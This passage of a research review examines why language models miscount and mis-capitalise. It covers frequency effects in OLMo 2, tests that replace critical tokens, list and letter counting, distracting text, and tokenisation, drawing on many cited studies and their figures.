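Li and colleagues say OLMo 2 was pretrained on Dolma 1.7, and their public code searches that dataset by default. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* instead describes a pretraining mix of 3.90 trillion tokens, of which 3.71 trillion come from DCLM-Baseline, a separate set of filtered web pages. Academic papers, mathematical texts and encyclopaedia articles from Dolma 1.7 make up about 107 billion tokens, or less than 3% of the mix. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the 13B model was trained on 5 trillion tokens of this mix, so its training repeated some of the text. *OLMoE* (2024), which introduced the mix for a related model, describes Dolma 1.7 as the data for earlier OLMo models.

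STIM therefore compared OLMo 2's preferences with frequencies in a text collection that was mostly not the model's training text. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) also uses an index of Dolma 1.7 to study OLMo 2 13B.

The OLMo 2 models' own training data can be searched. Li and colleagues counted words with infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections, and infini-gram's *API Endpoint* lists an index of the training data for OLMo 2 13B Instruct separately from Dolma 1.7. In April 2025, seven months before Li and colleagues presented STIM at a conference, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) described a tool that searches the full training data of the 32B version. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to assume that a matching document caused the model's output.

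The mismatch probably matters little for short, common phrases, because two large collections of mostly English web text should rank them in much the same order. It could matter more for the local score, which is based on the longest match and so often relies on rare sequences. Dolma 1.7 also lacks the examples that developers later used to teach OLMo 2 to follow instructions, and a phrase like "'of' becomes 'of'" is more likely to come from such an example than from an ordinary web page. Li and colleagues' code lets users choose the index, so anyone with enough computing time could repeat the analysis on the right text.

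Infini-gram's counting methods may also favour local patterns. It counts exact sequences of tokens precisely, but when it looks for two terms near each other, as the mid-range and long-range scores require, by default it only considers terms within 100 tokens of each other. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, Infini-gram estimates the count from a random sample of documents, and according to its documentation, a search for two common words such as "birds" and "oil" may return zero. Such errors tend to weaken a correlation, so more distant words could have more influence than the scores indicate.

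### Frequency as a cause

Even with perfect labels and the right text, a correlation with frequency would not show that frequency caused the error. A model's preferences should generally follow the frequencies in its training text, whether its answers are right or wrong. Frequency and the model's probabilities can also agree because both reflect meaning. For example, "Paris" often follows "the capital of France is" because it is the correct answer.

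A better test changes the influence of frequency and observes whether the errors change. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, did this for the overall frequency of tokens, regardless of context. They found that several families of models encode this frequency along a single direction in the last stage of their calculation. The model's prediction can then be approximated as:

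*P*(token) ∝ (overall frequency)^λ × (support from the context)

The larger λ is, the more the model favours common tokens. At λ = 0, overall frequency has no effect.

Researchers changed λ at every token while Llama 3.2 3B Instruct worked through 1,536 school mathematics problems step by step. Reducing λ to 65% of its normal value removed a net 14.3% of the errors, which would raise accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%. Increasing λ lowered accuracy, and so did equally large changes in a random direction. In one problem about sharing cookies at a party, the unmodified model wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, then left the host out of the count. With λ reduced, the model wrote "invited" in place of the comma, counted the host and reached the correct answer. The unmodified model had given "invited" a probability of 16% but wrote the more common comma instead.

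This is good evidence that frequency can cause some errors in written steps. The effect is modest, since about six errors in seven remained even with the best of the settings tried, which produced the 14.3% figure. The improvement was statistically significant in only two of the nine models Liu and colleagues tested.

Overall frequency is also unlikely to explain why models wrongly capitalise small words. In ordinary text "of" is far more common than "Of", so a general preference for common tokens would push the model towards the correct form. If familiar patterns cause this mistake, they must be specific to certain contexts, such as headings or lists of capitalised words. None of these studies changed such patterns to test their effect on titles.

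### Replacing a suspected token

Researchers can more easily test whether a particular token caused a wrong answer. They keep the model's text before the suspected token, prevent the model from writing that token, and let it write the rest again. If the new answers are right much more often than answers that continue from the original token, the token contributed to the failure. Li and colleagues did not run this test on the tokens STIM identified.

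In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on mathematics problems with seven models of up to 8 billion parameters. At each token of an answer, they had the model write 64 new continuations and recorded the share that reached the correct result. They call a token a cliff token if this share falls by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors, a margin that allows for random variation. In one answer, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 1,092 as 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13. The first 7 should have been a 3, and most continuations from that token failed.

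The researchers then took each wrong answer that contained a cliff token and generated new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, 60% of single attempts succeeded when they started just before the token and 23% when they started just after it. With 64 attempts per problem, every model solved every problem at least once when starting before the token. Starting after it, the models solved between 67% and 100% of the problems, depending on the model and the problem set.

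Because Ko and colleagues used new continuations for this comparison, the difference cannot come merely from selecting tokens that looked bad by chance. However, finding the cliff tokens in 1,610 answers took 4,047 hours on high-end graphics processors. The method also allows the model to choose the same token again, which works when the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. OLMo 2's greedy decoding would choose the same token every time, so a test on Li and colleagues' answers would have to forbid that token.

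In an earlier experiment, described in *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) stopped a model from writing the token that led it to a wrong answer. They looked for the first token after which all 64 continuations failed and later tokens offered almost no chance of recovery. When the model had to write something else at that point, about 30% of single attempts succeeded, and with 64 attempts it solved more than 90% of the problems. In their main example, replacing "owed" with "paid" led the model to a correct solution.

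Lin and colleagues also compared these critical tokens with the errors that people had marked. The two differed in 65 of 100 answers to school-level problems and in 87 of 100 answers to harder ones. This is a problem for STIM because GPT-4o marks tokens that look wrong, and these may not be the tokens that caused the mistake. A word that looks fine can set the model on a bad approach several steps before the first false statement.

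A replacement test also needs a control, because regenerating the rest of an answer gives the model another chance to get it right, whichever token the researcher replaces. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) uses random tokens as the control and reports that replacing critical tokens improved accuracy much more. For STIM, the natural control would be a low-scoring token from the same step.

A failure to recover would be harder to interpret, because findings differ on how much changing one step affects the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that changing an intermediate number in a multiplication often changed the later steps and the result in the expected way. But in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), altering a single step usually had no meaningful effect on whether the model reached the right answer,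 apparently because other steps contained the same information.

For titles, a replacement would probably fix only the word that the step concerns, so the researcher should check whether that word is right in the final title and count whole titles separately.

A successful replacement would show that the token mattered, but not why the model wrote it. To test whether familiar local patterns explain the mistakes, a researcher could change the wording before the token, for instance from "'of' becomes" to "write 'of' as", while keeping the task the same. A search of OLMo 2's training text would show how often a capital follows each wording. If these patterns cause the mistakes, the model should write "Of" more often after the wording that is more often followed by a capital in the training text.

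## Counting items in a list and in a short description

Writing out steps hardly changed OLMo 2 13B's accuracy on the fruit-list task that Li and colleagues gave it, even though steps should help more with counting than with capital letters because they can hold a running tally.

### Two kinds of fruit

Each list contained two kinds of fruit, and the question asked how many times one of them appeared. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest fruit names, then chose names that occur between about a thousand and ten million times in their text collection. The lists had 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 items. The base set had 6,000 lists of common fruits, each with at most 20 items. The long-tail set had 17,500 lists, which were longer or included rarer fruits such as ugli. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

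| Set | Direct | With steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40.5 | 43.1 | +2.6 |
| Long-tail | 21.4 | 19.2 | −2.2 |

Reasoning step by step raised the number of lists counted correctly by about 160 in the base set and lowered it by about 390 in the long-tail set. These are net changes, so, as with titles, many more lists could have switched between right and wrong. The long-tail set also combines longer lists with rarer fruits, so its lower accuracy does not show which of the two made counting harder.

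In both sets, the first mistake in a faulty answer typically came around the eighth step, so longer lists don't seem to make the first mistake come earlier. But even the shortest lists had ten items, so a model that tends to make a mistake near the eighth step will often do so before it reaches the end.

Li and colleagues include a model's faulty answer in a prompt for GPT-4o. The answer is about a list with oranges in places 1, 3, 7, 8 and 10. The model correctly named the first, third and seventh items as oranges, but then skipped the eighth and named the ninth, which is a banana. It wrote a sentence only for the items it took to be oranges, so it had to keep track of the bananas in between without writing them down.

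### The "pitanga" answer

In another example, the list has nine items, with "pitanga" in positions 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9 and "yumberry" in the other three, so the correct answer is six. The model goes through ten items, one more than the list contains. It reports "pitanga" at positions 1, 2, 5, 7 and 10, of which only the first two are correct, and answers five.

Li and colleagues trace the wrong "5" to the word just before it, because "appearing 5" is common in their text collection. The token's local score is 0.81, compared with a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. However, the model also lists five positions, so it may simply have totalled a list that was already wrong. In that case, the familiar phrase isn't needed to explain the error.

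The model writes "5" before it lists the positions, so it may have picked the number first and then found enough positions to match. Replacing "5" with "6" would help test this. If the model then listed six positions, the positions would depend on the number. If it still listed five, they would more likely come from enumerating the items.

The printed list may be faulty, because the shortest lists in the experiment should have had ten items. If a yumberry is missing after the third item, the pitangas would be in places 1, 2, 5, 7, 9 and 10. The model's count of ten elements would then be right, and its only mistake would be leaving out the ninth item. This close match makes a printing error plausible. The model's pitanga total would still match its own list of positions rather than the fruit list.

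### Miscounts in the demonstrations

Each prompt contained eight demonstrations, and Li and colleagues print one for each format and set. The step-by-step demonstration for common fruits lists one apple and nine oranges but gives the number of oranges as eight. Its final answer, one apple, is correct. The demonstration for rare fruits also gives eight of one kind and one of the other, a total of nine items.

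The direct demonstration for common fruits has a different fault. Its printed list contains ten oranges and no apple, but the answer given is 1. In the step-by-step version, the eighth item is an apple, so this could be a printing error that the model never saw.

If OLMo 2's prompts did include these miscounts, the comparison between the two formats is less reliable. A demonstration with a wrong intermediate count and a right answer could lower step-by-step accuracy by suggesting that the steps need not match the list. It would not affect direct answers, which have no intermediate counts. A wrong answer in a direct demonstration could lower direct accuracy instead. It is unknown whether either effect occurred, so the small changes in the table may not be due to the steps alone.

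The printed step-by-step demonstration also doesn't go through the items. It reads "Looking at the list, we see" and then gives the two totals. A model that copied this method would have to find each total in a single prediction, just as it does when it answers directly. OLMo 2 usually named the items in turn, but seven of the eight demonstrations are unpublished, so it is unclear how many of them did the same.

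### Items that mark their own place

Enumeration worked much better in an experiment with a larger version of the same model. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models how many items were in a bracketed list of 3 to 15 items. When OLMo 2 32B had to reply with only a number, it was right on about 30% of lists of common words. In a second test, on 120 lists of 10 to 15 items, it had to write out the items first. It was then right on every list with an even number of items and on 97% of those with an odd number.

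When answering directly, another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, counted every ten-word list correctly but only 5% of eleven-word lists, for which it tended to answer 12. When it wrote out the items first, its accuracy was between 98% and 100% on both odd and even lengths.

Tokenisation does not explain these errors well. Ait Hou and colleagues also made lists of random strings, which took about four times as many tokens per item as common words. All seven models counted the random strings more accurately, with OLMo 2 32B's accuracy rising from 30% to 45%. The strings were also more distinctive than ordinary nouns, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

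Several differences could explain why enumeration helped so much more here than with fruit. The model was larger and the lists were short. The question was also simpler, because a model that numbers the items as it writes them can use the last number as its answer. With two kinds of fruit, it has to keep a separate tally of one kind. Also, no word appeared twice in a list, so the last word written showed how far the model had got. In a run of four apples, the word "apple" does not show which of them comes next. Ait Hou and colleagues did not test these differences separately.

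Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, looked at how a model keeps its place when the items are distinct. They scattered up to 20 short records through a long passage and asked how many there were. Thinking mode raised accuracy, averaged over passage lengths and record counts, by 28 to 63 percentage points in each of the 12 model groups. Without thinking mode, median accuracy in passages of about 1,000 tokens fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty.

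When two of the smaller models answered directly, parts of their attention mechanism spread their weight across all the records. In thinking mode, similar parts concentrated on the next record to be listed. The researchers also used Qwen3 8B's internal activity to predict how many records it had passed. Their predictions were right 98% of the time in thinking mode and 46% of the time without it, which suggests that writing each record down helps the model represent its position much more clearly.

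The model must still find the right record at every step, so a small chance of error at each step compounds, as it does across the words of a title. Gemma 4 E4B in thinking mode was right 43.3% of the time for five records in a passage of 20,000 tokens. If its misses were independent, it would have missed about 15% of the records. In passages of 1,000 tokens, it was right every time.

### Long rows of identical items

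In a row of identical letters, no item stands out to help a model keep its place. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models sequences such as "a, a, a" and asked how many letters there were, lengthening the sequence by one letter at a time. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time. Accuracy usually stayed near 100% up to this point and then collapsed. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627.

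The table shows several models that the researchers tested with reasoning switched off and on.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |

Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352, each tested in only one setting. Newer models are not reliably better. Opus 5 appeared to do worse than the much older Claude Opus 4, though this may be chance, since repeated tests of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%.

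Across 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, the median change from turning it on was zero items, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens. Sixteen of the models used up their token limit while reasoning. Quadrupling that limit raised the median change to only one item.

These models can follow other simple rules for much longer. Claude Sonnet 5 followed a chain of about 300 links, each naming the next word to look up, and kept a running total through 320 additions and subtractions. Both figures are more than three times its counting capacity. Dai and Fan argue that a written result helps only if the model can connect it to a place in the input. Each link in the chain has its own words, so the model can find where it stopped. But when it writes "57" while counting a row of identical letters, nothing in the row shows which letter is the fifty-seventh.

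The model could try to avoid this problem by copying the row and numbering the copy, but it can also make mistakes when copying. When Dai and Fan asked for an exact copy with no counting, Gemini 3.7 Flash managed about 420 items and Claude Sonnet 5 about 448. On longer rows, Gemini left out whole blocks of items and Claude repeated material.

Dai and Fan also sorted 697 wrong answers from models with reasoning switched on, according to what the written reasoning contained.

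| What went wrong in the written reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|
| The model counted its own copy or numbered list, which no longer matched the input | 247 |
| It kept rechecking until it ran out of tokens, or the result never reached the final answer | 195 |
| It counted the input but made a slip, such as misjudging the size of the last group | 151 |
| It chose a number before counting, or described a method without counting | 104 |

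One model numbered items up to 1,000 before writing that it still needed to count the actual string. In 434 of the 697 cases, the final number did not follow from the visible reasoning. But some companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so part of the missing work may have been hidden.

A model can also list the right number of items and still state the wrong total. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), two recent models had to list the objects in images and state how many there were. The length of GPT-6.1's list differed from the true total by 0.04 objects on average, but the total it stated in the same answer was off by 7.78. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 0.02 and 10.48. A more accurate way to get the total is therefore to have the model write the list and an ordinary program count it.

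### An apple and an orange

Language models can miscount even two items. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) used questions that began with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ended by asking how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Between the statement and the question were one to five distractors, pieces of text irrelevant to the answer. In one set of 2,500 questions, the distractors were mathematical statements, for example about probabilities. In another 2,500, they were fragments of Python code that suggested other ways of counting.

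In the controlled set-up, the researchers told the model how much to reason, using a token limit and instructions ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink". For OpenAI's o3, they used its low, medium and high settings, since its reasoning cannot be switched off. They compared average accuracy at each level.

In the natural set-up, they asked the model to work step by step without mentioning a limit. They collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. They then calculated the accuracy of the shortest answers across all questions, then of the second-shortest, and so on.

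With mathematical distractors in both set-ups, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With code, it fell to about 80% in the controlled set-up and by less in the natural one. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, another model trained to reason at length, fell from 70% to 30% in the natural set-up with five mathematical distractors. Its accuracy showed no such fall in the controlled set-up and was fairly stable with code.

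OpenAI's o3 was steadier with mathematical distractors, possibly in part because it tended to write less than the other two. With code distractors, its accuracy rose with more reasoning in the controlled set-up, though from a lower level. These are all 2025 models, so the figures are weak evidence of how often newer ones make the same mistake.

The written reasoning suggests how the errors arise. A model often began with the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, then returned to the details and reached a wrong conclusion. Gema and colleagues note that the models tried to use everything in the prompt. This is sensible for most school problems, where every number usually matters, but not when the prompt contains irrelevant text.

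Familiar wording can have a similar effect. In a further set of 812 questions, the researchers imitated famous puzzles. One question described the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one, but models often recognised the birthday problem and began its usual calculation. In the controlled set-up, o3 became more accurate when the researchers added distractors, apparently because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

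### Whether longer reasoning causes the errors

The natural set-up compares answers to the same question, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain why longer answers were worse. But a model may become distracted first, which would then cause both the longer answer and the error.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model starts working on the irrelevant mathematics in 30% of its answers. Those answers are always wrong and always longer than the others, and length does no harm in itself. With five answers to each question:

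- the longest is wrong if at least one of the five is distracted, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%
- the shortest is wrong only if all five are distracted, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.2%

Accuracy would fall from 99.8% for the shortest answers to 17% for the longest, even though length caused none of the errors. This drop is steeper than the one Gema and colleagues measured for DeepSeek R1.

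The controlled set-up is better evidence of the effect of reasoning length because the researchers chose how much the models reasoned. R1's drop in accuracy did not appear there, so its long answers may have been mainly a result of distraction. Claude Opus 4 became less accurate in both set-ups, which makes it more likely that extra reasoning did some harm.

Even the controlled set-up leaves some doubt, because the amount of reasoning requested was only modestly related to the amount the model wrote, and an instruction to "ultrathink" might signal that the question is difficult. A more direct test would take one unfinished answer and make the model stop there in some runs and continue in others, much as researchers have forced models to reason for longer in string conversion tasks.

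### Different mistakes, different remedies

Models get the fruit lists and the two-fruit questions wrong for different reasons. In a long list, the model has to work through the items to find the total, and it can lose track. This is more likely when the list is longer or the items are similar, even if the prompt contains nothing irrelevant. With just an apple and an orange, the model is unlikely to lose track because the answer is available at once, and writing out steps mainly gives it more chances to bring in the wrong material.

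For a long list, giving each item its own number or label before the model sees it should help, because each written step can then refer to one particular item. Asking for a direct answer would remove the enumeration that Ait Hou and colleagues found useful. For a short description, a direct answer may be better, and removing irrelevant text should help whichever format the model uses.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, measured the effect of irrelevant text on a wider range of tasks by adding distractors to eleven existing tests of reasoning, document search, tool use and safe behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document added, and to 48.0 with misleading text written to resemble the question. A distractor on the same subject is evidently harder to ignore, which fits the way mathematical statements misled models asked to calculate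 a number of fruits.

With the misleading text present, changing the prompt raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3 4B, only from 24.6 to 25.0. Training the model with rewards for correct answers raised the score to 31.5, and adding a reward for picking out the useful information raised it to 33.4. Lee and colleagues also found that, when distractors were present, accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer, but here too the model may have written more because it was distracted.

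## Counting the letters in a word

Written steps usually help a model count letters. In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) tested nine models on four spelling tasks, using 500 randomly chosen English words for each task. GPT-4o, the strongest of the nine, counted the occurrences of a letter correctly in 82.4% of cases. When it reasoned before answering, its accuracy approached 100% on all four tasks.

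The table shows the percentage of correct answers before Xu and Ma asked the models to reason. The smaller models have 7 to 16 billion parameters.

| Question | GPT-4o | Eight smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a letter occur in the word? | 82.4 | 27.2–60.8 |
| Is a string such as "raw" part of the word? | 87.4 | 50.3–73.0 |
| How many letters does the word have? | 92.0 | 26.0–74.6 |
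| How many different letters does it have? | 89.2 | 4.4–70.2 |

Reasoning step by step also helped the smaller models. All four reasoning methods that Xu and Ma tried greatly improved accuracy, although the paper charts the gains without giving percentages. The most reliable method was to have the model write five step-by-step answers and take the most common result, since a mistake in one answer is unlikely to recur in most of the others. In one example, Llama 3 8B said that "confusable" has two a's when it answered directly, but correctly found one when it reasoned in steps and spelled out the word.

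It is hard to tell how much of GPT-4o's improvement came from the steps. Xu and Ma did not restrict how GPT-4o answered the original question, so it may already have reasoned about some words. Its accuracy also rose to 93.4% without any request for steps when they asked how often a letter appears in a word, instead of "How many r's". From that baseline, asking for steps added at most seven points instead of eighteen.

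Most of the letter-counting questions also had the same answer, "one". The letter always occurred at least once and the average count was 1.22, so at least 78% of the words must have contained it only once. A program that always answered "one" would have beaten all eight smaller models and come close to GPT-4o or even beaten it. But the program could not have approached 100%, as GPT-4o did with steps, so GPT-4o must also have counted most of the repeated letters correctly.

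Xu and Ma then trained Llama 3 8B on 10,000 letter-counting questions with worked answers. Its accuracy on that task rose from 34.6% to 70.4%. But its accuracy at counting how many different letters a word contains fell from 57.8% to 35.0%, so learning one procedure evidently did not teach it to count in general.

### From the spelling to the answer

For a model that reads "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry", counting the r's in steps should go like this:

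| Token in the question | Letters the model writes | r's so far |
|---|---|---|
| str | s, t, r | 1 |
| aw | a, w | 1 |
| berry | b, e, r, r, y | 3 |

The model can first go wrong when it spells out the word. If it writes the "berry" in "strawberry" with one r, even a correct count will give two. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o mini had to count the a's in a string of a's and b's. The string had six, but the model left one out when it copied the string. It then listed the letters again with all six a's and still counted five.

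Double letters make both spelling and counting harder. After writing the first r of "berry", the model has to write another before the y, and it can easily leave one out or add one. Zhang and colleagues print a second answer, in which GPT-4o mini numbered each letter as it went. It skipped from 11 to 13 and shortened a run of three a's to two. The model correctly counted the letters it had written, but the total was one too low.

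A model can also miscount letters that it has spelled out correctly. Zhang and colleagues compared a general request to think step by step with an instruction to write the running count after each letter. They used strings of 30 to 40 letters, with every letter in its own token. Writing the running count raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 34.9% to 56.1% for a's and from 42.7% to 70.8% for b's. With the general request, the model sometimes noted whether a letter matched but did not write the new total, so it had no written count to continue from.

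Finally, the model may report a different total from the one it reached, as in the earlier example where a model found one r and then answered two. Scoring can also add errors. Xu and Ma's program took the last number in each response as the answer, so it would have marked "There are 3 r's among the 10 letters" as wrong.

### Repeated letters

Researchers disagree about whether tokenisation is the main reason for these mistakes. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, argue that the main difficulty is counting itself. They gave eight models 10,000 words and asked them to reply with only the count of each letter in each word. They marked a word wrong if any letter count was wrong. GPT-4o got 17% of the words wrong, and four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters got between 63% and 74% wrong.

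The researchers then calculated how strongly these errors correlated with several features of the words. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation among the eight models. "Repeated letters" means the number of letters minus the number of different letters, which is two for "strawberry".

| Feature of the word | Correlation with errors |
|---|---|
| Frequency in ordinary text | −0.05 to 0.02 |
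| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Repeated letters | 0.45 to 0.72 |

Models made about as many errors on common words as on rare ones. If they mostly recalled counts they had seen in training, they should have done better on common words. In every model, errors correlated most strongly with repeated letters. Most models could not reliably count a letter that appeared more than twice.

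The models rarely reported letters that were not in the word, so they seem to recognise which letters a word contains but have trouble counting them. When a letter occurred two or three times, most wrong answers were too low. Fu and colleagues suggest that models may favour the answers zero and one because most letters appear in a given word once or not at all. This does not explain why most models' wrong answers were too high when a letter occurred once.

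To test the effect of tokenisation more directly, Fu and colleagues looked at letters that occur exactly twice in a word. They compared cases where both letters fell in the same token, like the two r's in "berry", with cases where they fell in different tokens. The error rates were similar. If the main problem were adding up counts from different tokens, letters split between two tokens should have caused more errors.

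This evidence is useful, but it does not rule out tokenisation as a cause. In both cases, the letters were usually inside longer tokens, so the model still depended on having learned how each token is spelled. The comparison only changed where the repeated letters were, so to test the effect of tokenisation, a researcher has to give the model separate letters.

### Giving the model separate letters

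Xu and Ma put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters of a word, and they also changed the tokenisation directly so that the model received each letter as its own token. Feeding in single letters gave results similar to or worse than those from ordinary tokens. Xu and Ma conclude that tokenisation does not cause the counting failures.

Zhang and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, finding that separating the letters greatly improved step-by-step counting. An earlier table gave GPT-4o mini's results for the letter a. The table below adds other letters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all its results are for step-by-step counting. Each figure is a percentage of 1,000 strings.

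| Model and letter | 10–20 letters, joined | Separate | 20–30 letters, joined | Separate | 30–40 letters, joined | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, b | 47.7 | 96.5 | 9.4 | 90.0 | 2.7 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, e | 55.2 | 97.7 | 12.2 | 89.3 | 2.1 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, z | 59.1 | 98.4 | 22.1 | 93.8 | 7.3 | 74.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a | 86.3 | 93.0 | 62.4 | 87.8 | 50.6 | 87.3 |

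Claude gained less than GPT-4o mini because it was already much better with joined letters. For Claude, commas alone worked better than the quotation marks and commas used in the table, reaching 91.4% on the longest strings. The researchers suspect that the extra punctuation made Claude's written steps too long.

GPT-4o mini's errors also suggest that tokenisation contributes to miscounting. When it counted a's in the longest joined strings, every wrong answer was too low, as would happen if the model missed letters inside longer tokens. When the letters were separated, some answers were too high, and most errors were small.

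Reasoning steps may help explain why the two results differ. Xu and Ma did not ask for reasoning when they tested separate letters, while Zhang and colleagues saw their largest gains when models reasoned step by step. A model may need both separate letters and a written tally. When GPT-4o mini answered directly, separating the letters in strings of 20 to 30 letters raised its accuracy at counting b's only from 14.0% to 30.2%.

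The experiments also used different material. Zhang and colleagues used random strings made up of two different letters, in which the letter to be counted could occur ten times or more, while Xu and Ma used real words, in which it usually occurred once. A model that loses count after several matches would struggle with the strings even if it could count the letters in most words.

Even so, a difference in material does not fully explain Xu and Ma's result. Their smaller models got many of the short words wrong, so separating the letters could have improved their scores a lot. A better comparison would use the same words with their letters joined and separated, and test each version with and without step-by-step reasoning. Many of the words should have repeated letters, since otherwise a model could score well by always answering "one".

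### Common letters

Fu and colleagues found more errors on common letters such as e than on rare ones. They attribute this to repetition, since a common letter is more likely to occur several times in a word.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a letter's frequency in text affects counting, using strings of 80 to 100 letters drawn at random from z, b, r and e with equal chances. When GPT-4o mini reasoned step by step and the letters were separated, it counted the z's correctly in 61.6% of strings but the e's in only 51.9%. Repetition cannot explain this difference, because each letter occurred about equally often. The researchers suggest that a common letter's embedding carries more information from its many uses in text, which could make the letter harder to pick out, but they did not test this.

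### Word length and token length

*CharBench* measures these effects in ordinary text on a much larger scale. Its questions about counting and locating letters draw on 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. The seven models tested had to reply with only a number, so the results concern direct answers. On average, they counted a letter correctly 77.3% of the time, but correctly gave the position of its first occurrence only 43.6% of the time and of its last only 32.4%.

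The table shows the average correlation between several features and correct answers. A negative number means that accuracy fell as the feature increased.

| Feature | Counting a letter | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to the question | −0.307 | −0.306 | 0.071 |
| Length of the word | −0.209 | −0.185 | −0.185 |
| Number of tokens in the word | −0.048 | 0.000 | −0.039 |
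| Length of the token containing the letter | – | −0.230 | −0.148 |

The true count, which is the number of times the letter occurs in the word, had a correlation of about −0.31. This agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding that repeated letters are difficult. Word length mattered somewhat less, at −0.21, and the number of tokens hardly mattered, at −0.05. None of these features predicts errors very well. Squaring the correlations shows that the true count accounts for about 9% of the variation and the number of tokens for about 0.2%.

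Tokenisation may still make counting harder, even though the correlation with the number of tokens is weak. A longer word usually has more tokens and is harder to count. But of two words with the same length, the one with more tokens has shorter tokens, which may make its letters easier to identify. These effects could partly cancel out.

Token length had a clearer effect on locating letters. To give the position of the first e in "cheese", a model needs information about where that letter falls within its token, not just whether the token contains an e. Hiraoka and Inui's probes, described earlier, identified the later letters of a token less accurately than the first. Longer tokens have more of these later letters, which may be why accuracy was lower for them. For GPT-4o, the best model in the test, accuracy in these two tasks correlated more strongly with token length than with any other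 feature the researchers measured.

In another benchmark, the number of tokens appears to matter much more. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to count all the letters in a word, rather than the occurrences of one letter. Without thinking mode, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With thinking mode, it fell from 100% to 75%. The two sets of results come from partly different models, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of thinking alone.

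Word length could explain much of this fall. A one-token word such as "getter" or "terminal" is usually shorter than a six-token word, and Larni and colleagues did not compare words of the same length. The correct answer in this task is the word's length, so if models are less accurate on larger counts, as the CharBench results suggest, they should do worse on words with more tokens even if tokenisation has no effect.

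For each English word, the researchers generated a string of random letters of the same length, which helps to separate the effect of length from that of tokenisation. The tokenisers split the random strings into about 5.4 tokens per ten letters, compared with 3.4 for the English words. If having more tokens caused the errors, the letters in the random strings should have been harder to count.

With four demonstrations, accuracy was higher on random strings than on English words in nine of the eleven combinations of model and mode. Qwen3.5 9B, for example, got 97.0% of the random strings right and 79.0% of the English words. The two exceptions were Qwen3.6 27B in thinking mode, which got everything right, and the smallest model, Qwen3.5 2B, which did better on English words.

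The number of tokens is therefore unlikely to explain why long words are difficult. Word length probably explains much of the fall in accuracy, and the number of letters in each token may explain some of the rest. Larni and colleagues attribute most of the errors to letters being hidden inside tokens. In one of their examples, Gemma 4 31B read "undeclared" as "unde", "cl" and "ared" and gave its length as 11 instead of 10.

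However, hidden letters do not explain why the models were most accurate on one-token words, since all the letters of these words are inside a single token. Many of these words are common and short, so the models may have learned their lengths. The sample was also small, with 43 of 44 answers correct in the group without thinking.

A fairer test would compare English words of the same length and similar frequency that have different numbers of tokens. If models counted the letters in ten-letter words more accurately when the tokeniser split those words into more tokens, the hiding of letters inside tokens would be a likely cause of errors. If the number of tokens made no difference, word length would better explain the fall in accuracy.

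### How models rebuild words from letters

A model may put separate letters back together before it uses them. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions in which every letter was its own token. Two of the models still answered most questions correctly, although all three had been trained on ordinary tokens. On a set of easy science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 93.3% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 95.6% to 93.3%. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell much further, from 88.6% to 52.8%.

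To see how the models handled the letters, the researchers examined their internal activity after each layer. At every letter, they compared this activity with the embeddings in the model's vocabulary and recorded the five best matches. They then checked whether these matches included the tokens that the ordinary tokeniser would have used. The recovery score for a layer is:

*R* = (number of different ordinary tokens found among the matches) / (number of different ordinary tokens in the question)

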